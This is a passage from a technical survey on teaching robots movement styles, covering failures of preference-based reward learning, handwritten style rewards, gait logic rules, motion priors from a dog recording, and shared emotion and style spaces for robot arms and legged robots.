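In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how such networks fail. For each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, they recorded 324 runs of a skilled policy mixed with varying amounts of random action. A program with access to the true reward compared every pair of runs, which gave 52,326 labels per task. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

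| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward caused the failure, not the learning algorithm. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward would have scored only 3.4. The failed policy had learned to fold the arm up and spin it very fast. Joint speed was very slightly correlated with success in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The trained arm spun far faster than any recorded arm, so even this small weight added more reward than reaching the target.

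The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the patient's mouth and then on behind the head. Let *x* be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind. A sensible reward is −|*x*|, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the mouth, −|*x*| and *x* are equal, so comparisons between spoons that approach from the front fit both rewards equally well. Past the mouth, −|*x*| falls while *x* keeps rising, so a robot rewarded for *x* keeps going. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data.

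Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, from the reward model's input helped the reaching arm a great deal. Errors in the labels hurt the trained policies even when the reward model remained highly accurate on new pairs. One model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. The reward model also needs data on whatever the trainer is judging. Without measurements of the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A reward model for walking could fail similarly if the trainer dislikes heavy footfalls but the model receives no data on contact with the ground.

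Scratching improved greatly only after the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal for whether a scratch had occurred. So a person still had to define the key event, which is much of the work that comparisons are supposed to save.

These results don't transfer directly to the Walker because the labels were collected before training, a practice that had already failed in 2017. Tien and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 50 rounds of new comparisons from the latest policy, and the reward still led to poor behaviour. This may be because most of the new comparisons were between a new run and an old one, so few compared the robot's latest behaviours with each other. The Half-Cheetah was a partial exception. With 7,140 or more labels, its learned reward was roughly right, probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, whereas style rarely depends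 on a single measurement.

Later researchers still treat the problem as open. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses simulated tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes, but the cubes also differ in colour, so a reward model may learn to favour a colour instead of the larger size. The paper proposes collecting people's reasons along with their choices. For the Walker, a reason such as "this one uses both legs" would rule out many explanations that the choice alone leaves open.

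### Training a second robot on the same reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a Half-Cheetah with a method close to PEBBLE that included the relabelling but not the initial exploration. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new robot from scratch.

The number of comparisons stayed at 2,000, while the first robot's total training varied from one to eight million steps. More training improved the first robot but made the second one worse. With eight million steps, most clips showed the first robot already running well, so the labels held little information about clumsy movement. A new robot moves only clumsily at first, and the reward model's scores for that movement were largely guesswork.

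Averaging several reward models may help. In a small grid world, robots trained on a single frozen model sometimes earned almost no reward, but every new robot trained on the average of five models did at least as well as the original. Single networks tend to produce stray high rewards where there is no data, and averaging reduces them. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that a fix that works in a grid world may not work at a larger scale.

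Lee and colleagues' 200 labels produced a policy that walks on two legs, which is enough for someone who only wants that policy. They report no test of whether the learned reward can train a new policy, so whether it is reusable is unknown. Starting from a written reward may be safer, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired rewards could reliably train new policies. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic problems, but it eventually made the results worse in the insulin-dosing task.

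### Searching harder for a high score

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens as a robot searches harder for actions that score well on a learned reward. At each moment, the computer takes the next 20 actions from a policy copied from earlier runs, simulates 256 random variations of them, and scores each variation with the reward model. The robot then acts on a weighted average of the variations. Harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring variations.

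In one task, an arm had to open a drawer. The copied policy opened it in all ten runs, and hard search with the true reward improved its score further. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their scores. The reward model trained on these labels matched 97% of the human choices held back for testing. Gentle search with this reward model opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs, but hard search never opened it. In a recorded failure, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

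The cause was the 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When a program ranked all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did just as well with 55 random pairs removed. With the 55 difficult pairs removed, it never opened the drawer. This is worrying for teaching style, because people find the finer differences hard to judge, and those differences are often what they want to teach.

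Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound on the damage:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

Here σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans. An error that affects all the plans equally does no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking. The factor *s* measures how selective the search is. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best *k* of *N* plans, *s* is √(*N*/*k* − 1).

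If the predicted scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best quarter average about 1.3 above the mean. Their *s* is 1.7, so choosing them guarantees a gain as long as σ is below about 0.7. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but its *s* is 16, so choosing it guarantees a gain only if σ is below 0.18. Although real errors seldom match the worst case, the calculation shows how a reward model can be accurate enough for gentle search but not for hard search.

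Ordinary accuracy tests give little warning that a reward model will misjudge a planner's candidates. A drawer model fitted to 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of new pairs from the original data, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with the true scores. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in a reward model that judges robots from images. That model's errors were hidden in the cases that optimisation makes more common.

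Hard search helped at every number of labels tried in a window-opening task, so it is not always harmful. The experiments were all simulated, and only the two researchers labelled the arm tasks. Collecting labels from the planner's own attempts helped most. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from these attempts, the average score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. PEBBLE similarly gathers its labels from the robot's latest behaviour, but the protection lasts only while someone is still answering queries.

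## Styles written by hand as reward terms

Some styles are easy to measure. On a robot with a head, a sad walk can be a walk with the head down, and a program can read the head's angle many times a second. An engineer can write a measurement like that directly into the reward, without a trainer's feedback. Roboticists have done this for moods, for a robot's priorities and for whole gaits.

### A happy, a neutral and a sad walk

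In *EmoLo*, Kobayashi taught three moods to Open Duck Mini V2, a small, cheap, open-source robot with two legs and a movable head. A single policy produces all three and receives the mood as an extra input. Each training episode uses a randomly chosen mood.

The reward is the sum of a locomotion part and a style part. Kobayashi took the locomotion part unchanged from the robot's open-source project. The style part uses two measurements, the pitch of the head and how fast that pitch changes:

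| Mood | Target for the head | Effect of moving the head |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.3 radians up (about 17°) | Earns a bonus |
| Neutral | Level | None |
| Sad | 0.3 radians down | Costs points |

For a happy walk, the style reward at each step is

style = gate × [ 2.0 × exp(−(pitch − 0.3)² / 0.05²) + 0.6 × tanh(|pitch speed| / 0.5) ]

The sad version has −0.3 as its target and a minus sign in front of the 0.6.

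Both terms have a maximum value. The exponential equals 1 when the head is exactly on target and drops to 0.37 when it is 0.05 radians (about 3°) off. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the robot can never earn more than 0.6 by shaking its head. Without that limit, faster shaking would always earn more reward, as faster spinning did for Tien and colleagues' reaching arm.

The gate is close to zero when the robot is commanded to stand still, so that expressing a mood doesn't interfere with its balance. When it walks, it can earn up to 2.6 per step for the happy style, about as much as the 2.5 for matching the commanded velocity. The robot can tilt its head while walking, so the two rewards don't compete. If they did, making them nearly equal would be risky.

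Kobayashi tested each mood on a five-second walk straight ahead, first in simulation and then on the real robot without retraining. The robot completed the walks, holding its head highest in the happy walk and lowest in the sad one. A simulated robot trained without the style part of the reward kept its head near its usual position.

The reward thus produced the motion it was written to produce, but Kobayashi reports no ratings from people who watched the robot, so whether it looks happy to them is unknown. The movement term depends only on speed, so a nervous tremble can earn as much as a cheerful bob. The controller also accepts a head angle as a direct command, which Kobayashi held at zero throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an operator could get much the same effect by tilting the head. Kobayashi acknowledges that the style appears only in the head and leaves the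 rest of the body for later work.

### One quadruped with adjustable priorities

A fixed reward commits the robot to one set of weights. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, leave that choice open until the robot is running. They wrote three objectives for a four-legged robot:

- Tracking rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate.
- Stability penalises bouncing, rocking and tilting of the body.
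- Efficiency penalises motor torque, joint acceleration and sudden changes of action.

The user gives each of the three objectives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. During training the computer draws new weights for each practice run and passes them to the policy as an input, so one policy learns a behaviour for every mixture.

A few terms stay outside the user's control. They reward the robot for lifting its feet for long enough, using all four feet and keeping a normal posture. Someone who asks for an efficient walk presumably still wants the robot to lift its feet. When the researchers made these terms a fourth adjustable objective, falls in a simulated test rose from 6% to 21.8% of runs.

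The researchers also kept every weight at 0.1 or more during training, because a robot with no reward for tracking may never learn to walk.

They tried four settings on a real Unitree Go2. One was balanced, and each of the others put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on the other two. They ran each setting under three kinds of command: a recorded sequence that they replayed identically every time, fast driving by joystick, and slow driving by joystick with near-stops. Each of the 12 combinations had five trials. These are the averages for the replayed commands:

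| Setting | Position error (m) | Energy per metre (J) | Peak tilt (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| Tracking | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| Stability | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| Efficiency | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |

In the replay trials, each specialised setting did best on its own measure, improving on the balanced setting by 18% to 24%. The paper's headline improvements are larger, at 39% for position error, 30% for energy and 59% for tilt, but they come from the joystick trials. A person drove the robot in those trials, so the commands differed between settings, which makes the replay figures more reliable.

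The gait changed too, although no objective prescribes one. The tracking setting produced long swings of the feet, and the efficiency setting produced short, low steps. The stability setting fell in between, with the feet lifted more clearly. In the replay trials, the efficiency setting also changed its motor commands 36% less abruptly than the balanced one, so it is probably the closest of the four to a calm walk, though the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge calmness.

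The names of the settings only roughly describe their behaviour. In fast driving, the stability setting had a smaller position error (0.92 metres) than the tracking setting (1.19 metres). In slow driving, the stability setting kept the body level but had an average velocity error of 2.2 metres per second, more than twice the highest forward speed commanded in training.

### A trot as a logical rule

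An engineer who wants a particular gait can describe it by which feet touch the ground, and in what order. In a trot, the front left leg moves with the back right, then the front right with the back left. A reward that depends only on the robot's current posture cannot specify this order. If the reward is given for having a diagonal pair of feet in the air, the robot can earn it by holding that pose.

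DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, solve this with a *reward machine*, a short list of stages with a logical condition for leaving each one. A trot needs two stages:

1. The machine stays in the first stage until the front right and back left feet are in the air and the other two are on the ground. It then switches to the second.
2. It stays in the second stage until the front left and back right feet are in the air and the other two are on the ground. It then returns to the first.

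The program multiplies the ordinary walking reward by 1,000 on any step when the machine switches. The robot gets nothing extra for holding a pose, because only the next pose in the order triggers a switch. Since the bonus multiplies the walking reward instead of adding a fixed amount, its size also depends on how well the robot does the walking task. Leaving aside the penalties, a robot that trots on the spot when told to move at 1 metre per second gets about a third of the bonus it would get at the right speed.

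The robot would get the most reward by switching as fast as it could, so the researchers set a minimum number of steps between switches. The user can change this number while the robot walks. At 50 steps per second, a minimum of 6 allows a full trot cycle every 0.24 seconds, and a minimum of 12 allows one every 0.48 seconds.

The policy also receives the current stage as an input, which identifies the next pair of feet. When DeFazio and colleagues removed that input, the robot learned more slowly on all six gaits they tried. Giving the policy a record of the previous 12 steps didn't make up for the loss. No gait needed more than five stages. Two of the gaits were new to the research literature, and all six worked on a real Unitree A1 outdoors without further training.

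A reward machine's conditions are either true or false. *Signal temporal logic* also measures by how much the robot meets or misses a condition. For example, a rule might require that the body always tilt less than 0.2 radians. If the largest tilt in the last 0.6 seconds was 0.15, the margin is +0.05. If it was 0.25, the margin is −0.05. An "always" rule uses the worst margin in the period, and an "eventually" rule uses the best. The robot can therefore earn reward for getting closer to a trot before it achieves one.

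*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) describes the trot with three such conditions. Diagonal legs must move nearly in time. Exactly two feet must be on the ground for a large enough share of the period, and they must usually be a diagonal pair. The program combines the three margins into an average weighted heavily towards the worst one, so the robot can't easily make up for a missed condition by doing very well on another. It then squeezes the result to between −1 and 1 and adds similar terms for safety and speed.

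The researchers tested a simulated robot at nine speeds, expecting it to walk, then trot, then bound (landing on the front legs together, then the hind legs) as the speed rose. With a conventional hand-written reward, the robot held 1.9 metres per second in all 20 runs but never switched to a bound. With the logical reward, it used the expected gait at every speed but held the highest speed in only 70% of runs. Ten steps were a long enough period for the conditions to cover, but when they covered only one or five, the robot still matched the commanded speeds without reliably using the right gaits.

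The researchers judged the gaits from video themselves and did not test a real robot. Switching between gaits was less reliable than keeping to one. The best version switched from a trot to a bound in 50% to 90% of attempts, depending on the speeds, but nearly always failed to switch back.

These methods work because an expert can describe the style in terms a program can check. Animal gaits suit these methods unusually well because each has a known order of footfalls, but no such sequence defines a graceful walk. Even for the trot, Atasever and colleagues took the numerical limits from recorded runs by specialist policies, 50 per gait, rather than deriving them from first principles. They therefore first had to train robots to walk, trot and bound by other means.

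### Style from a recording of a dog

*Adversarial motion priors* take style from recorded movement, so nobody has to define the style or judge clips of the robot. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd that paced, trotted, cantered and turned on the spot. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues converted the dog's movements to fit the joints of a Unitree A1 robot.

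A second neural network, the *discriminator*, receives two successive states and learns to output 1 if they came from the dog and −1 if they came from the robot. The program turns its output D into a reward:

style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for a movement the discriminator classifies as the dog's, 0.75 for an uncertain case (D = 0), and 0 for a movement it classifies as the robot's. As the policy gets better at moving like the dog, the discriminator trains on the new movements and gets better at distinguishing them from the dog's. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a simple reward for following velocity commands.

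Escontrela and colleagues compared three policies at four speeds. They measured energy use by the cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed.

| Source of style | Cost of transport |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 to 14.0 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Recording of the dog | 0.9 to 1.1 |

With no style reward, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs so violently that the researchers didn't risk trying this on the real robot. The hand-written terms eliminated most of the wasted energy, and the recording reduced energy use by a further 21% to 32%. These terms came from earlier work by other researchers, and Escontrela and colleagues don't report retuning them to save energy, so a better hand-written reward might have narrowed the gap.

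The method needs a recording of a body similar enough to the robot's, moving in the desired style. A trainer who wants the robot to move more cautiously than the dog did has no obvious way to specify that. And because the discriminator is a neural network, nobody can read it as they could read the 13 terms.

The recording doesn't have to cover everything the robot will do. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2023), in *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild*, tested robots on simulated stairs. Those trained with plain motion priors never succeeded, and those trained with a complex handwritten reward succeeded 52% of the time. The paper's own method, which also learned its style from a German shepherd, succeeded 99% of the time. It first trained a policy that was given information about the terrain, then trained a second network to infer that information from the robot's sensors.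 The dog's style was evidently compatible with climbing stairs once the robot could sense them better.

### Balancing style against the task

Even when an expert can name and measure a style, the reward for it can fail if its weight is wrong. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* gives an example from video games. A character has to get around two walls to reach a goal. If it is rewarded only for getting there quickly, it scrapes along the walls, which no human player would do. The designer wants a more central path, so the obvious fix is to add a style reward that penalises being close to a wall.

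A weight on style that is too small has no visible effect, while one that is too large makes the character take an equally odd path far from the walls. In the worst case, the character goes to the point farthest from any wall and stays there, never reaching the goal. Trying each new weight can take hours of training.

The robots that succeeded also needed someone to balance their reward terms. Wang and colleagues call the ratio of task to style "quite critical" to performance, and they used the same weights as Escontrela and colleagues, 0.35 and 0.65. The balanced setting in *PROMO* reproduces a reward that engineers had already tuned for walking. When Mousa and colleagues made the stability and efficiency terms two to five times larger relative to tracking, the robot walked worse and responded less well to the user's weights. A user can safely adjust the three weights because an expert has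 already chosen the scales of the terms.

Microsoft Research tried two remedies. The first, potential-based reward shaping, subtracts the previous step's style reward from the current one. The character gains reward when it moves to a better position and loses the same amount when it moves back, so it can't build up reward by sitting far from the walls. The team reports that task performance stayed high and the character showed the desired style.

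That result is a little puzzling, because the exact form of this technique provably leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. A fully trained character should therefore go back to scraping the walls. Training may have stopped before that happened. Another possible explanation is that, with a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting the whole of the previous step's reward leaves about 1% of the original style reward, which would amount to using a much smaller weight.

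In the second remedy, the designer replaces the ratio with the worst acceptable task performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. The program raises the weight on style while the character does better than this limit, and lowers it towards zero as performance approaches the limit. In a test, the character started with a task reward of 150. With the limit also at 150, it could not give up any task reward and stayed by the walls. As the designer lowered the limit towards 110, it moved farther from them. The designer still has to decide how much speed to give up for the style, but no longer has to guess what behaviour a four-to-one weighting of style to task will produce.

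### Reading, repeating and reusing a reward

Once a written reward works, anyone who knows the robot can read it. If viewers think the sad duck hangs its head too low, an engineer can change −0.3 to −0.2 and retrain. With a reward model, someone would have to compare more clips and hope the model learns the difference. Logical rewards also make failures easier to diagnose, because each condition has its own margin. After a bad run, Atasever and colleagues can check whether the robot tilted too far, overloaded a motor or had too few feet on the ground.

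But reading a formula is a poor way to notice what it leaves out, as the one-legged walker showed.

A written reward also gives the same movement the same score every time, without anyone having to judge it. This matters for research that needs many training runs. To test their method, DeFazio and colleagues trained four versions of the policy five times for each of six gaits, a total of 120 runs. If each run had needed its own 700 labels, as in the 2017 experiments with human trainers, people would have had to answer 84,000 queries.

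Handwritten rewards are also easy to reuse in other projects. DeFazio and colleagues took their walking reward from other researchers' earlier work. Five of its penalties, on vertical motion, rocking, torque, joint acceleration and changes of action, have the same weights in *PROMO*, which a different group published two years later for a different robot.

Reward terms for style are harder to reuse across robots than terms for ordinary walking. The two-stage rule for a trot should suit almost any four-legged robot that can sense its feet touching the ground, but Kobayashi's formula for sadness requires a robot with a head.

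## From one learned style at a time to a shared space of styles

Kobayashi made a robot look sad by lowering its head. A robot arm has no head, so Zhou and Dragan used the gripper at the end of the arm, and used human comparisons to learn how much its height and direction should matter. They taught the arm three styles, each from scratch. Other researchers have since put many styles into one shared space, so that a label for one style also helps in learning the others.

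### Happy, sad and hesitant arms

To decide what to measure, Zhou and Dragan recorded an actress doing everyday tasks in different styles. In the sad style she dipped her head and kept her arms close to her body. In the happy style she held her arms further out. The researchers turned these observations into three features of an arm's motion, each averaged over the whole movement, and made the style cost a weighted sum of them. The computer fitted the weights to a person's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula:

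| Feature | Weight for happy | Weight for sad |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance from base to gripper | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Height of gripper | −0.79 | 0.42 |
| Angle between straight up and the gripper's direction | 0.38 | −0.50 |

The weights define a cost, so the arm avoids whatever has a positive weight. The sad arm therefore stays close to its base, low and pointing down, while the happy arm moves high with its gripper up. The researchers had also expected the happy arm to reach outwards, but the weight on distance was near zero, which they could see at once because there were only three weights.

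Hesitation depends on timing, so the hesitant style needed more features. The computer stores a motion as ten positions equally spaced in time, and the distance between consecutive positions shows how fast the arm moves. Zhou and Dragan added these nine distances to the first three features. The fitted weights rewarded speed over the first four intervals and penalised it over the last five, so the arm slowed down as it approached its goal.

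They trained a second version of each style without designed features. A neural network took the raw positions and produced a cost for each step. The teacher doesn't have to know what to measure, but the network has far more numbers to learn, with 1,365 even without its first layer, compared with three weights for happy or sad.

Both versions learned from 16 answers for happy, 16 for sad and 15 for hesitant. To get many training examples from each answer, the researchers rotated both motions in a pair by the same angle around the vertical axis and kept the answer, since a motion that looks sad facing north should look just as sad facing east. The Hopper's backflip took 900 answers, but the Hopper had to learn the task as well as the style.

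Sixty people then rated motions for starting points and goals not included in training. They rated both versions as significantly more expressive of the intended style than a neutral motion, with no conclusive difference between the two. In their own words, they often described the sad motions as "sad", "slow", "tired" or "depressed", and the neutral one as "normal". In a second study, 30 people ranked the happy, sad, hesitant and neutral motions by how well they expressed each style. Both versions again did better than the neutral motion, and happy was the easiest style to identify.

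When viewers had to pick the most expressive motion, they favoured those from the designed features for happy and sad and those from the network for hesitant. This fits the idea that features work best when an expert knows what to measure, though the results depend on one trained cost function per style and could partly be luck. Designed features also limit what the arm can learn. The network could in principle learn to reward a cheerful bounce that leaves all three averages unchanged, but an arm using the designed features can't learn one, however many answers people give.

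### Emotions as points in a space

Sixteen answers per style is manageable for three styles, but thirty styles would take 480 answers, and the trainer would have to name them all in advance. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion*, avoided this by using a model from psychology that describes an emotion with three numbers from −1 to 1: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how energetic it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Sadness is near (−1, −1, −1), joy is near (1, 1, 1), and fear, which is unpleasant, agitated and powerless, is near (−1, 1, −1).

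A neural network predicts these three numbers for a motion. The style cost is the squared distance between the prediction and the emotion that the robot should express:

style cost = (valence − target valence)² + (arousal − target arousal)² + (dominance − target dominance)²

Suppose the network places a slow, slouching walk at (−0.8, −0.6, −0.9). Its cost is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.21 if the target is sadness and 9.41 if the target is joy. The same prediction also gives a cost for every other emotion, including ones no trainer mentioned. The planner adds this cost to the ordinary task cost, as Zhou and Dragan did.

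The trainer labels motions in rounds:

1. The computer chooses a batch of target emotions and plans a motion for each with the current network.
2. The trainer watches each motion and gives the three numbers for the emotion it seems to express.
3. The computer refits the network to all the labels so far and starts the next round.

The targets in the first round are random. After that, the computer uses a list of 1,672 emotional words with published ratings to pick targets in parts of the space that contain many words but no nearby label, so it makes few queries about combinations that people have no common word for.

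A trainer can also answer with a word or sentence, which a program converts into the three numbers. Sripathy and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently when they gave the numbers directly. People find it hard to score style, but three separate scales with clear meanings may be easier to use than one scale for "calmness".

### How much labelling a shared space saves

Sripathy and colleagues compared the shared space with a method inspired by Zhou and Dragan's, which learned a separate cost function for each emotion. They tested both methods in simulation, on a vacuum cleaner that collects dust in a two-dimensional world and on Cassie, a person-sized biped. Each method received 80 labels to learn two, four or six emotions. The shared space learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of emotions. With six emotions, the method that learned them separately had only about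 13 labels for each.

Part of this gain comes from larger labels, since each contains three numbers in the shared space and only one in the separate method. But the researchers also tried a version of the separate method that received a score for every emotion with each motion. The shared space performed as well as that version, even with six emotions, when the shared-space labels contained half as many numbers.

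The trainer in these tests was a program that computed the three numbers from simple rules, such as taking Cassie's dominance from the height of its head. It then judged the finished motions by their positions in the same three-dimensional space. The tests therefore show how much the space reduces labelling if emotions are points in it, but they cannot show whether people see a robot's motion that way.

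A study with 12 people, aged 20 to 27, is better evidence on that point. Each person labelled 40 motions of the vacuum robot, which took about 30 to 40 minutes. The robot then performed three tasks in each of six emotions (sadness, joy, fear, confidence, anger and patience). Training had included no questions specifically about these emotions. The participants rated each motion against the opposite emotion on a seven-point scale, then chose the best and second-best match from the six.

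People recognised the intended emotion significantly more often than chance on every measure and for all six emotions. They could usually tell it from its opposite, about equally well for each emotion, but their success at naming the exact emotion varied a good deal.

The participants judged only the robots they had trained, so the study doesn't show whether a stranger would recognise the emotions. The participants may well have disagreed. The paper illustrates three users' robots, and for two of those users anger involved more speed, jumping and arm movement than it did for the third. Differences like these are the reason to let each user train a model instead of writing one formula for anger.

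Forty labels in 30 to 40 minutes is 45 to 60 seconds per label, though some of that time may have been spent waiting for the computer. At five seconds per comparison, a typical pace in the 2017 experiments, 16 comparisons for each of six emotions would take eight minutes. The robots and clips were different, so these times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a shared space may not save a trainer time when the list of styles is short and fixed. A shared space is more useful when nobody knows in advance which styles the user will want.

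### Choosing a style with a click

Many styles are not emotions. Someone may want a robot arm to keep further away while it pours their coffee, and valence, arousal and dominance are of little help with that. In PECAN, Nemlekar and colleagues let demonstrations define the space instead. The method has no reward function. It uses three neural networks:

- The task encoder works out which task a demonstration shows.
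- The style encoder reduces the way the task was done to a point on a line, in a square or in a cube.
- The decoder rebuilds the whole motion from the task and the point.

Training reduces the difference between the original motion and the rebuilt one, but this alone doesn't produce a space people can use, because the same point might mean "keep your distance" for pouring coffee and "come close" for handing over a plate. So people also label the most extreme demonstrations to show which ones from different tasks share a style. A second training term moves demonstrations with the same label to the same point and those with different labels far apart, which puts the extremes at the ends or corners of the space. The unlabelled demonstrations mostly fall in order between them.

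In a driving simulation, when the researchers labelled intermediate styles instead of extremes, each point in the style space still produced a similar style across tasks, but moving through the space no longer changed the style steadily. Without any labels, the same point produced different styles in different tasks.

They then tested PECAN with 14 people and a real UR5 robot arm. The style was the distance the arm kept from the person, which participants set with a slider. For each participant, the researchers trained a model on eight demonstrations, two of them from that participant. Participants practised on handing over a plate and placing a cup, where they could preview the motion in simulation. Then they had to find a given style for pouring coffee without a preview. Participants needed significantly fewer attempts with PECAN than with an earlier method called SeGMA, and 11 of the 14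 preferred PECAN. Five complained that the SeGMA slider behaved inconsistently from task to task.

The comparison with preference queries is more relevant to robots that learn from human choices. Ten people adjusted a simulated car to a target speed and following distance, once by clicking in PECAN's square and once by choosing between pairs of drives. The query method already had speed and following distance as features, while PECAN had to learn its space of styles from 24 demonstrations. Users needed an average of 6.1 clicks or 7.2 queries, not a significant difference. Seven of the ten preferred clicking.

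Ten new participants then practised with each method for ten minutes before finding four target styles. They needed 2.1 clicks per style compared with 3.9 queries, a significant difference, and nine of them preferred clicking. When using queries, some users reached the limit of ten attempts per style without finding their target. One reported often having to choose between more speed with more distance and less speed with less distance, when the target needed one to go up and the other down.

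These counts leave out the demonstrations that someone must collect before PECAN can be used. A click and a query also take different amounts of time, and the researchers did not compare total time. Even so, people who often change a robot's style will probably prefer a map they can learn. People who set a style once and keep it may find it easier to watch and choose, which some participants said they liked doing.

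The map also becomes harder to build as it gains dimensions. PECAN needs a labelled demonstration for every corner, which means four demonstrations for two dimensions and eight for three. If the map has one dimension too few, different styles get squeezed together and are no longer in order. If it has one too many, the extra dimension picks up differences between tasks, so the same point no longer gives the same style in every task.

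### "More gently than before"

Some PECAN users wanted labelled axes on the square, or wanted equal movements across it to produce equal changes. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, including Nemlekar, 2026) addresses both problems for tasks where the robot's touch matters, such as wiping a table. The user describes the change in words, and a language model picks the point.

The method reduces each demonstration to one number, *z*. A policy learns to copy the demonstrations when given the right *z*, and a second training term spaces the numbers evenly. For each pair of demonstrations A and B, the term is

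spacing error = (|z of A − z of B| − β × difference between the motions)²

where β is a scale that the program also learns. If a firm wipe differs from a medium one as much as the medium one differs from a light one, their numbers should be equally far apart. The language model receives the range of *z*, a description of each end, the current value and the user's request. It answers with a new number.

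Under its instructions, a request for "slightly more" should move *z* by 10% to 20% of the range, and "much more" by 30% to 40%. Suppose 0 is the gentlest wipe, 1 is the firmest and the robot is at 0.6. A request for a slightly gentler wipe should move it to between 0.4 and 0.5, and "much more gently" to between 0.2 and 0.3.

Robledo and colleagues tested wiping in simulation, with 30 demonstrations at five heights (a lower wipe presses harder on the table). They also tested T-shirt folding on a real arm, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness, while a human operator held the other shoulder of the shirt. The requests came from a second copy of the language model, which had extra information about the tasks, rather than from human participants.

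TacStyle came closest to the target styles on both tasks, using descriptions of only the two extremes. Policies that took the language request directly did about as well when every training style had a description, but much worse when only the extremes had one. The even spacing made little difference in wiping but a large difference in folding, where the styles are more complex.

The methods differed more clearly on relative requests. The researchers started from the tightest fold and asked five times to "fold a bit more loosely than before", then started from the loosest fold and asked three times for a tighter one. TacStyle's folds changed step by step in the requested direction. The other policies soon settled on one tightness, which was much the same whether the request was for looser or tighter folds. Telling them how the previous fold had turned out didn't help.

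This success is largely due to the written instructions, which already specify how far "a bit" should go. The language model only has to work out the direction and strength of the request, and the evenly spaced numbers make the result predictable. Real users may be vaguer than a language model that knows the task. The researchers also measured errors in the gripper's position rather than the force on the table or cloth, which is what a person asking for gentleness cares about.

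### Preferences outside the space

PECAN and TacStyle assume that the space already contains the style the user wants, and their experiments ensured that it did. Nemlekar and colleagues gave participants target styles drawn from the space, and the TacStyle requests described targets between the two extremes. In the emotion study, people could use their own idea of anger, but they had to judge the results by choosing from six emotions, with no option for "none of these".

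A user whose preference is outside the space may get no warning. TacStyle's language model must always answer with a number inside the range. Someone who asks for a gentler wipe than the gentlest demonstration gets the gentlest one again, and someone who asks the robot to wipe in circles still gets a straight wipe at some pressure. A request to wipe "firmly but slowly" also fails, because one number cannot set both force and speed. With PECAN, a user can at least click around the square and discover that nothing fits, but to add a missing style variable, they would have to demonstrate and label its extremes. Sripathy and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their emotional space, where fear and disgust are so close together that a robot meant to look disgusted may look afraid.

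The failure can also be partial. *Flexible Motion Generation from Language and Style References* (2026) describes a system that animates human figures from a text prompt and an example of a style. When the example comes from outside the system's training data, the result is "hit or miss". The figure still does what the text describes, but the style is muted. A robot that failed this way would complete its task, so a check on task success would miss the problem. The system also reproduces some styles from its training data poorly, because it smooths away rapid or abrupt limb movements.

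A robot could instead try to detect when it doesn't understand. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include height above the table. An ordinary learning method picks the best explanation available, however poor, and may change something other than height.

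Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well any of its explanations fits. They assume that people usually choose pushes with a low cost under their true preference:

probability of a push ∝ exp(−β × cost)

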